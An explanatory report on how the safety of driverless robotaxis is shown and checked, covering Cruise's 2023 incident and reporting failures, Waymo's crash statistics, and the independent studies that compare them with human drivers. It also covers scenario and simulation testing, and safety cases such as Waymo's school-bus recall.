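By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew the car had dragged the woman. Cruise met several agencies that day and planned to show them the full video without describing the dragging aloud. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, poor internet connections kept some officials from seeing the video clearly or in full, and Cruise's staff did not tell them what they had missed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Cruise had shown it only the part up to the first stop, but Cruise disputed this.

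Cruise also omitted the dragging from its written reports to NHTSA. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. But in a deferred prosecution agreement of November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and the California Public Utilities Commission $112,500. These sums were small for a company that General Motors had funded with billions of dollars. Losing its permits did more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

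Officials may hear even less about a dangerous manoeuvre that doesn't end in a crash. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the UN reporting rules, points out that the rules require a report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not when it reaches one in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other road users on the way.

### A whole fleet stops

Waymo designed its cars to treat a junction with failed traffic lights as a four-way stop. According to the company, they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions on 20 December 2025, during the San Francisco power cut. But Waymo's remote staff received more requests to confirm crossings than they could answer promptly, and the cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

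Waiting times rise quickly once a fleet outgrows the staff who answer its requests for help. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute, and each car drives for ten minutes between requests. The staff can then keep only 400 cars moving. In a fleet of 500, the other 100 are waiting, for an average of two and a half minutes each. In a fleet of 1,000, 600 are waiting, for an average of 15 minutes each. Each car added beyond 400 leaves one more car stopped and obstructing the road.

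Other drivers can usually get around one car that waits at a junction for two minutes, but a hundred such cars can block the streets that fire engines and the operator's own recovery crews need. Each car may still have made a reasonable choice given what it could detect. The EU and Chinese rules on stopping places apply to one vehicle at a time, so a fleet could block a district even if every car in it complied.

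Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the number of requests but removes some of the human checks that Waymo had introduced as a precaution. More staff would also help, but a company would have to pay them to be available for events that happen a few times a year. CBS News lists another such event, traffic disruption involving Waymo's cars during the city's Fourth of July fireworks.

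The order in which cars stop matters as well. During the power cut, Waymo suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. An authority might have good reason to use remote termination on a whole fleet, such as a dangerous defect, but it would need a similar plan to keep hundreds of cars from stopping in live lanes at once.

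## How much can test miles, fleet records and simulation show?

Monitors, fallback manoeuvres and operating limits can work in a demonstration and still fail in traffic, so developers and regulators also want to measure how often a car crashes. The obvious method is to drive many miles and count the crashes. This works well for minor crashes but badly for deaths, because deaths are rare.

### Miles without a death

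Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash. Its true rate of deaths may still be well above zero, because the fleet may have been lucky. If deaths happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of seeing none in n miles is e<sup>−λn</sup>. The highest rate that the clean record leaves credible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

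e<sup>−λn</sup> = 0.05

λn = ln 20 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/n

A million clean miles therefore rule out rates above about three per million miles, but not a rate of two.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to American roads, where there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of human driving. A fleet must drive 3/(1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to drive that far. A single death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

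The test is also hard for a good car to pass. A car as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times safer would still fail about one time in four. Smaller improvements take more miles to demonstrate. Cars 20% safer than human drivers would need roughly five billion miles before their record could be expected to show any improvement.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) says it may therefore be impossible to measure driverless cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the road.

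In a footnote to its 2022 regulation, the European Commission suggests 10<sup>−7</sup> deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing an automated driving system (ADS) to market, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. By the same formula, showing that an ADS meets this criterion takes about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need just over two years to accumulate those hours. At an average of 25 mph, the criterion equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well under half the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

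No new manufacturer could produce that evidence before approval. For most uses, EU rules still limit each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year, and a fleet of that size would need five and a half years to produce it. The regulation lets a maker use other metrics and methods if it can show that they lead to an absence of unreasonable risk, so in practice the figure is a target for the maker's analysis rather than something a test fleet can confirm.

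### Old miles and new software

The formula assumes that the rate stays constant, but developers keep changing the software. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and receives a new release every six weeks, so each release drives 24 million miles. If nobody dies, the upper limit for that release alone is about 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, more than eleven times the human rate.

Test miles driven on earlier software releases still provide some evidence about a new one, because most of the car's behaviour usually carries over. However, it is hard to show how much carries over. When engineers change one line of ordinary code, they can often work out which functions it affects, but retraining a network may change its response to scenes unrelated to the reason for retraining.

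Waymo combines the miles from all its releases. It points out that researchers did the same with automatic emergency braking, even pooling different manufacturers' systems, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. It also says that recent miles dominate because the fleet has grown so fast. Combining the miles is a sound way to measure the service's effect on road safety so far, but it cannot show that a new release is safe. Waymo relies on separate tests of each release for that.

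Researchers can get answers sooner by counting less severe crashes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that comparing two crash rates takes fewer miles when crashes are frequent and when the difference between the rates is large. Waymo had driven 6.1 million miles with trained operators at the wheel, which was enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions but not in severe ones. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have an estimated 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so an autonomous fleet would need to drive about 800,000 miles without one to show that it matches them.

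Minor crashes, however, may be a poor guide to deaths. Speeding and drunk driving play a large part in fatal crashes among human drivers, and a driverless car does neither. It might instead have a rare failure that seldom causes minor crashes but is deadly when it occurs, such as not detecting a lorry stopped across a fast road.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes on surface streets with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, which are Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

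| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault. Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, and calculates human crash rates from police records and state estimates of miles driven. It leaves freeways out of both sets of data and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

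The improvement differs greatly by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with the 404 expected from the benchmark. A car can do much less to avoid being hit from behind than to avoid running a red light, and front-to-rear collisions fell by only 48%, to 88 from an expected 169.

The reduction in serious injuries is the most striking figure but the least precise, because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 predicted. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction, which reflects only chance, is roughly 85% to 99%. The count could also rise, because Waymo needs a police report to classify an injury as serious and lists the case as unknown if it has not obtained one.

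In the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues analysed the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, which were 96% below the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Junction crashes that set off an airbag were 91% below it (95% confidence interval 76% to 98%).

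An earlier study by the same group found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The estimate has hardly changed since, although the mileage has grown almost fortyfold and Waymo has entered new cities, so the first result is unlikely to have been luck.

### Insurance claims and an outside study

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police records. In a 2024 study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, Di Lillo and colleagues compared liability claims by other people against Waymo with those against human drivers, adjusting for where they drove. In 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims and no bodily injury claims. By the 3/n formula, its true rate of injury claims could still have been as high as 0.8 per million miles.

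A later study with Swiss Re covered 25 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, property damage claims were 88% lower and bodily injury claims 92% lower than for human drivers in general. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer brakes and driver assistance explain little of the difference. Liability claims come closer to measuring fault than crash counts do, but Waymo took part in both studies.

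The most useful independent analysis comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, crashes off public roads, crashes under manual driving and events that were not crashes, such as a parking barrier touching the car. That left 736 crashes across all operators. At least two of the three researchers then had to agree on whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, and they settled the remaining disagreements by discussion.

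Only 22% of the crashes were judged reportable, even counting the doubtful ones. Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo, over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas would be expected to have 203 over the same distance. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

Judging from a short, partly redacted description whether someone would have called the police is subjective. Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the reports and found such signs in 16% of the crashes they had classed as not reportable. If they had wrongly excluded the same share of Waymo's driverless crashes, adding those back would bring the total to about 113, and Waymo's rate would still be 44% lower than the human rate.

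### Is the comparison fair?

The IIHS study compares 89 Waymo crashes with more than 24 million human ones. The human sample is large enough that its crash rate is known almost exactly, so the uncertainty comes from the number of Waymo crashes. If 203 Waymo crashes were expected, chance could easily produce 190 or 215, but not 64. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* is therefore wrong to object that the samples are too unequal for the comparison to mean much.

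The choice of human benchmark is a more serious problem. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS use 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Geography probably explains most of the rest, since Waymo weights its figure towards the busy streets where its cars drive and the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. Waymo's cars have similar crash rates in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but its reported reductions are 90% and 71% because the human benchmarks are so different.

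Combining the figures least favourable to Waymo is one way to test how much this matters. Waymo's rate of 0.67 includes minor injuries that nobody would report to the police, while the IIHS rate of 1.49 for human drivers across all four cities includes only police-reported injuries and has no correction. The comparison is rough because the periods and the mix of cities differ, but Waymo's rate is still 55% lower. This is fairly strong evidence of a benefit, though its exact size is uncertain.

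Another objection, made in the headline of Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026), is that the average human driver sets too low a standard. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. It uses a model of an attentive driver in simulation instead. By Waymo's figures, careful drivers would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average to match its cars. Some drivers may well achieve that, but the published data cannot show how many.

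Several other differences between the two sides could bias the result:

- Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Slow streets make severe crashes less likely, and no mileage figures exist that would allow a correction by speed limit.
- Some 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so this may work against Waymo.
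- In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, the car was empty. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate. It doesn't explain the airbag figures, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard.
- The 32% correction for unreported injuries is a national estimate that may not fit each city. Without it, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

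Critics and defenders can also mistakenly compare crashes with crashed vehicles. In the United States in 2022, about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles. An operator counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the human rate of crashed vehicles, 3.3 per million miles. Comparing it with the human rate of crashes, 1.9 per million miles, makes the operator look almost twice as bad as it is.

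No adjustment can yet show how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no deaths, one unchanging system and the national mix of roads, which includes rural highways. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not publish a separate death rate.

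### Operators with small fleets

All of this evidence concerns Waymo. No national rule requires operators to publish their mileage, and the others publish little or none, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise, Zoox or anyone else. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says even the Waymo result holds "on a limited scale".

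Mileage alone would do little to show that a small operator's vehicles are safe. After 500,000 miles without an injury crash, the upper limit on their injury-crash rate is six per million miles. That is higher than Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, so the vehicles could still be driving worse than people do.

Waymo's early months in Austin show how misleading a small sample can be. In the IIHS data, it had two reportable crashes there in about 560,000 miles, 3% above the human rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its injury-crash rate was 84% below its benchmark.

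*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared about one million driverless miles by Waymo in San Francisco with about 750,000 by Cruise. Cruise had the higher crash rate, but neither company had driven enough miles to show anything about serious injuries. Even if Cruise had caused none, the upper limit on its serious-injury rate would have been four per million miles, ten times Waymo's present benchmark for human drivers in the city.

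Researchers can compare the mix of crash types without mileage data, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does for every operator that reports to NHTSA. If junction crashes make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, the cars are relatively good at junctions. But these shares don't show whether an operator is safe, because a company with twice as many crashes of every type as human drivers would have the same mix.

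### Testing by scenario

A fleet has to wait for dangerous situations to happen, whereas a test engineer can create them. The European Commission's 2022 regulation divides the situations, or scenarios, into three types:

| Type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Foreseeable situations without danger | The car ahead slows for a junction |
| Critical | Unexpected conditions or limits of the system's abilities that call for emergency action | Low sun dazzles the camera as a pedestrian crosses |
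| Failure | A fault in the ADS or the vehicle | A camera loses power on a bend |

Manufacturers find scenarios by searching recorded traffic and crash data or by asking experts to work through what could go wrong. Recorded situations are realistic but include few of the rarest. Experts can add events missing from the recordings, but only those they think of.

Each scenario then needs numbers. "A pedestrian steps out from behind a van" becomes a set of ranges, such as a car speed of 20 to 50 km/h and a distance of 10 to 40 metres, and finally a set of exact values to test. Six quantities with ten values each give a million combinations. At ten minutes per run, testing them all on one track around the clock would take 19 years, so manufacturers run most of them in simulation.

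The EU does not accept simulation alone, so the approval authority must carry out or witness physical tests that fit the car's operational design domain (ODD). In one test, a dummy pedestrian crosses at 5 km/h. In another, the vehicle ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car. A third checks that the car does not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, position and road curvature, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune its car to a known test.

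### Replaying a drive with changes

Engineers can also build simulated tests from a real drive. The car's log records where everyone was and how they moved, so a simulator can replay the scene with new driving software, or with a pedestrian walking 20% faster. Engineers can create thousands of variations from one recorded near miss.

The weakness of open-loop testing, as the regulation calls it, is that other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. If the new software brakes earlier than the old, a recorded vehicle behind may hit the car, even though a real driver would have slowed down. A closed-loop simulator lets other road users react, but the result depends on a model of human behaviour, which may make them too polite or too alert.

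Waymo has used simulation to study deaths, which it cannot yet do from its fleet record. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights will not start many of these crashes, so the first result is less impressive than it sounds. The second is better evidence of how well the car reacts, though it covers only one small city and the kinds of crashes that humans cause.

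### Making rare events common

Random simulation wastes most of its runs on uneventful driving. Importance sampling avoids this by simulating dangerous conditions far more often than they occur and then correcting for the exaggeration. Each run counts with a weight:

weight = probability of the conditions on the road / probability of the conditions in the simulation

Suppose that one cut-in in 10,000 is very sharp, that the car crashes in 2% of the sharp ones, and that it never crashes in the others. The true risk is two crashes per million cut-ins. An engineer who does not know this can estimate it with ordinary simulation or by making half of the simulated cut-ins sharp:

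| | Ordinary simulation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 50 million | 10,000 |
| Sharp cut-ins | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Crashes | 100 | 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 |
| Estimated risk per cut-in | 100/50,000,000 = 2 in a million | 100 × 0.0002/10,000 = 2 in a million |

Both methods give the same answer with about the same precision, roughly plus or minus 20%, but importance sampling needs 5,000 times fewer runs.

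The saving depends on knowing how often sharp cut-ins happen. If the real figure is one in 2,000, the true risk is five times the estimate, and more runs won't reveal the mistake. The engineer also needs to know roughly which situations are dangerous. If the car also crashes when a motorcycle cuts in at dusk and the simulation never includes one, the estimate will be too low, even if it is precise.

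### Can the simulator be trusted?

A simulated crash rate is only as good as the simulated brakes, sensors and people. The EU regulation therefore requires manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible before an authority accepts the results. The main steps are:

1. Define what the simulator is for, which assumptions it makes and where it stops being valid.
2. Control its versions and the data behind it, so that every result can be traced to the exact set-up that produced it, and show that the staff are competent to use it.
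3. Check the code and estimate the numerical errors.
4. Vary the inputs to find out which ones affect the results most.
5. Compare simulated results with physical tests, using measures and tolerances chosen beforehand.
6. Estimate the remaining uncertainty and add a safety margin where necessary.

Suppose the simulator predicts that a car will stop in 20 metres, but track tests show that its predictions can be wrong by up to one metre. If the simulated car stops half a metre short of a pedestrian, the result does not count as safe, because the real car might hit the pedestrian. The manufacturer needs a margin of at least a metre, or a better model of the brakes.

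Manufacturers can make simulation more realistic by including real parts. They can run the driving software on an ordinary computer, connect the car's own computer to simulated signals, or put a whole car on a test track and feed it virtual traffic. Each step removes some modelling assumptions but makes the tests slower and more expensive.

Simulated braking is fairly easy to check because brakes' behaviour changes smoothly with speed and grip. Simulated perception is harder to check because a learned network may respond to image details that no engineer thought to reproduce. A simulated pedestrian who looks right to a person may therefore be easier or harder for the network to detect than a real one. Many simulators avoid this problem by giving the planning software a finished list of objects. They test how the car responds to pedestrians it has detected, but omit cases in which it fails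 to detect them.

The regulation requires enough comparisons to establish that the simulator will perform the same way outside the scenarios used to check it. This is the hardest requirement to meet, because manufacturers rely on simulation most for events that are too dangerous or too rare to stage, and they have the fewest real measurements of those events. The authority may run its own physical tests, but the manufacturer proposes the tolerances and has to justify them. Under the regulation, the authority also may not replace the manufacturer's judgement of the simulation team's expertise with its own.

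### A good average and a bad situation

A low crash rate can hide a failure in one situation because it averages over everything the cars do. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles and illegally passes one in 20. The fleet then makes five illegal passes per million miles. If one pass in 1,000 injures a child, this adds 0.005 injury crashes per million miles, less than 1% of Waymo's present rate. Few parents or regulators would accept such a car, despite the small effect on its average.

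Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses and drove into closed freeway lanes in the same years that their injury-crash rate was far below that of human drivers. Crash statistics do not include a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything. Waymo's published comparison also excludes freeways, so it provides no evidence about how the cars drive there.

A car might pass every track test and still be hit repeatedly by other drivers, and only the fleet record would show this.

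EU law requires the manufacturer to show that the ADS does not increase risk compared with manual driving, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. A large improvement at junctions therefore cannot make up for a worse record beside school buses.

Testers can also use the 3/n formula to choose the kind of test that suits a question. To establish with 95% confidence that a car wrongly passes fewer than one school bus in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure. At one encounter every 10,000 miles, a fleet would have to drive 30 million miles on unchanged software. On a test track, 3,000 runs of ten minutes each take 500 hours. The track runs count as 3,000 encounters only if they vary as real encounters do, with different buses, hills, weather and children, because repeated passes of the same parked bus provide much less evidence.

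## What is a safety case, and who checks it?

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a car is acceptably safe for a stated use. Test results, such as three thousand clean runs past a school bus, are only part of that evidence. The decision to let the car carry passengers also depends on the sensors, the fallback manoeuvres, the remote staff and the fleet's record. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, trace the idea to British rules of the 1980s for dangerous chemical plants.

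### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car detects a school bus's flashing lights". Evidence includes test results, hazard analyses and inspections. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers split a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each one directly with evidence.

The reasoning in a safety case is usually inductive, so even good evidence makes a claim probable rather than certain. A reviewer has to check both the steps and the premises, because correct steps from a false premise prove nothing about the car. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the link between them. For example, if a detection test included only buses in full daylight, that is a defeater for a claim about detecting buses on winter mornings.

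Many engineers draw the structure as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), where claims appear as "goals", evidence as "solutions" and the reasoning between them as "strategies". Others use tables.

### A branch about school buses

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its robotaxi is acceptably safe around stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. State law requires drivers to stop for a bus that shows its stop signals and to stay stopped. The developer defines "acceptably safe" as wrongly passing fewer than one such bus in 1,000, and splits the claim into five:

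| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software's rules match the law | Lawyers' review | The car stays in Texas | The service expands to a state with different rules |
| The car recognises the bus and its signals | 2 misses in 10,000 recorded encounters | Future encounters resemble the recordings | Few recordings show a partly hidden stop arm |
| The car stops and stays stopped | 6,000 varied test runs without a failure | The runs vary as real encounters do | Another function tells the car to move |
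| Remote staff do not send it past the bus | 1 wrong answer in 100 checked | Staff can see the signals on video | The staff member misreads the image |
| The other claims survive each software update | Repeated tests on every release | Engineers know what a change affects | A change elsewhere alters behaviour near buses |

The failures add up, even though each result looks good on its own. Missed signals cause 0.2 wrong passes per 1,000 buses. By the 3/n formula, moving off early could cause up to 0.5 per 1,000, even after 6,000 clean runs. If the car asks remote staff about one bus in 20 and they wrongly clear it one time in 100, their mistakes add 0.5 per 1,000. The total could be 1.2 per 1,000, so the evidence does not support the top claim. The developer could run more tests, or require a second person to confirm before any car passes a bus.

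The last two defeaters in the table have happened to Waymo. Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. According to the recall report that Waymo filed with NHTSA, this feature caused no trouble with stopped school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour. After that release, although the rule about school buses had not changed, the software sometimes determined that the car was in a bus's way and moved the car off while the bus's signals were still on.

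Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November and believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a failure by remote staff on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a bus and prompted a remote agent in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. A safety case that covered only the driving software would have missed this failure, because the software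 had already stopped the car.

### What the standards require

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is the main standard for safety cases of this kind. It contains a long list of topics, called prompts, that a developer must consider. Examples in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* include lightning striking a moving car and black tyre treads on fresh black asphalt. The prompts come in four grades, from mandatory to recommended. Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, said developers need to address only the prompts that matter for their vehicle.

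UL 4600 sets no pass mark and leaves the acceptable level of risk to society. UL (2023) describes the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. A developer can't avoid a prompt simply by excluding the condition it raises from the operational design domain (ODD). For example, if snow is outside the ODD, the developer still has to argue that the car can stop safely when unforecast snow falls during a trip, and that such snowfall will be rare enough for occasional stops in a live lane to be acceptable.

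UL 4600 is weaker on people. It requires a developer to identify where safety depends on staff, but doesn't specify how to make sure they do the job well. A company could follow the standard and list "remote agent confirms bus signals" in its safety case without good evidence that agents read the signals correctly.

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, published in April 2025, deals more with the engineering. Mudunuri and colleagues credit it with adding risk criteria, layered verification, validation metrics and monitoring after release. It also covers conditions outside the car, such as instructions for emergency crews and the organisation of a robotaxi service. However, ISO exempts systems already in operation or development when the document appeared, which includes most of the robotaxis now on the road. ISO marked the document for revision within eight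 months of publishing it.

The University of York publishes more detailed methods for building the argument. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the top claim into two claims, that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and that it stays safe when it leaves that context. To support the first, developers identify hazardous scenarios, define how the system must operate to avoid harm, and trace the resulting requirements through each level of the design. To support the second, they show that the system detects the boundary of its operating context, crosses it safely and has a plan for what to do outside it.

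SACE also identifies where a reader needs separate reasons for confidence. For example, a developer may show that it has dealt with all 400 hazards on its list, but it must also show why the list is complete enough. The method assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined, and it covers individual systems during development. An operator would need to extend it to cover hundreds of cars needing help at once.

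For learned components, SACE refers developers to a companion method, AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) introduced. Applied to a network that detects school bus signals, its six stages would run roughly like this:

1. Define the network's job and its part in the car's safety.
2. Turn "stop for school buses" into requirements for the network, such as detecting the lights from 60 metres in rain.
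3. Specify and collect data that covers those conditions.
4. Train the network and justify the design choices.
5. Test it on data that the training team has not used.
6. Install it in the car and check that it still meets the requirements there.

Developers produce part of the safety argument at each stage. This makes gaps in the data easier to find, but the developers still have to decide which conditions to put in the requirements.

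### How Waymo approves a release

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo builds its safety case. The paper sorts hazards into architectural, such as a blind spot caused by a sensor's position; behavioural, such as driving too close to a cyclist; and operational, such as an intruder getting into the car. For each acceptance criterion, the case has to show that the criterion is reasonable and give credible evidence that the car meets it.

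Waymo writes these arguments in tables. One column lists the limitations of the evidence, and another lists the alternatives the company considered and why it rejected them. The writers are safety specialists who did not develop the test methods. The methods' owners check the text for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

The safety case examines whether Waymo's way of judging releases is sound. The company judges each release separately, using twelve criteria that Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out:

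| Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, limited abilities, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | Weaknesses that an attacker could exploit |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that others start, compared with a reference driver |
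| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human driving |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and delays to others |
| Rules of the road | Scenario tests and rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Situations that could injure someone badly, and how often new ones turn up |
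| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by the worst plausible harm |
| Risk management | Known risks above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | New dangers in service, and whether to suspend it |

Each method has an owner who reports on how the release performed. A steering committee of senior managers weighs the reports and recommends whether to approve the release. The Safety Board approves the targets beforehand and the release afterwards.

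The board can approve a release with limits. It can leave denser fog out of the ODD, cap the fleet's mileage, allow fewer miles in a city with heavier rain, or send the release to a few cars first. A mileage cap, like a small service area, limits exposure while the company gathers more data, but it doesn't make any single mile safer.

Reviewers weigh the twelve results together without a formula. No criterion has automatic priority, although single events have blocked releases. This seems reasonable, since nobody knows how to add a cybersecurity weakness to a crash rate, but it leaves much to the judgement of people who work for Waymo. The company has not published the targets for its criteria, so outsiders don't know how good a result has to be.

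The criteria can also conflict. A car that avoids delaying others does better on the impeded progress criterion, but a feature with a similar purpose caused Waymo's cars to pass school buses. Gradual release did not catch the problem either. Waymo deployed the August software broadly in mid-September, and the first event it later traced to the change happened on 22 September.

### Indicators that can prove the case wrong

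Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in the rate at which cars passed buses with extended stop arms. That rate is an example of a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold that warns when a claim supported by evidence may be false. UL 4600 requires developers to plan for such monitoring.

Wagner and Carlan distinguish lagging indicators, which measure harm or near harm, from leading indicators, which measure its possible causes. For the school bus branch, illegal passes would be a lagging indicator, while missed flashing lights and wrong remote answers would be leading ones. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the company should find out why and correct the car or the argument, grounding the fleet first if necessary.

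Choosing the threshold is hard for rare events. Suppose a fleet meets 400 stopped buses a week and the developer claims that it wrongly passes fewer than one in 1,000. If the true rate is just at that limit, the fleet will make an average of 0.4 wrong passes a week:

| Alarm threshold | Chance of an alarm in a week at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of an alarm in a week at 1 in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 wrong passes | 6% | 19% |
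| 3 wrong passes | 0.8% | 5% |

With a threshold of three, false alarms are rare, but a fleet that has become twice as bad as claimed would drive for about 21 weeks, on average, before triggering an alarm. A large failure would show up much sooner. A fleet that wrongly passed one bus in 20 would do so about 20 times in the first week. Developers can detect smaller changes by adding up several weeks of data, but the warning comes later.

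An indicator also counts only what somebody detects. If a car fails to recognise a school bus, its own log may contain no sign that it passed one, so a developer that relied only on its cars' logs could miss the failures that matter most. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded passing vehicles, and the school district reported the incidents.

Wagner and Carlan want safety cases to be "live", with links to current test results and software, so that engineers can automatically find which claims a change affects. This might have helped in August 2025, but only if somebody had recorded that the bus branch depended on prediction through the feature for priority vehicles. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, recommends that operators document how they run the service, including what remote agents do, so that a change in operations also triggers a review of the case.

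### Independent checks

UL 4600 requires a self-audit and an independent assessment, but the assessor may be an employee of the developer. Koopman encourages companies to use outside assessors. The process does not lead to a certificate, and a company does not have to announce the result.

Waymo has gone further and hired the German testing company TÜV SÜD to audit its safety case and remote assistance programmes. The auditors spent several months on the work, according to Waymo (2025). For the safety case, they reviewed Waymo's policies for making claims and collecting evidence, and interviewed staff to check that they followed these policies. They assessed this programme against an industry guideline and the international standard ISO 15026-2. For remote assistance, they reviewed training and working practices and visited the site for several days. They found that both programmes conformed.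 An earlier review, announced in Waymo (2024), covered the company's work with emergency services.

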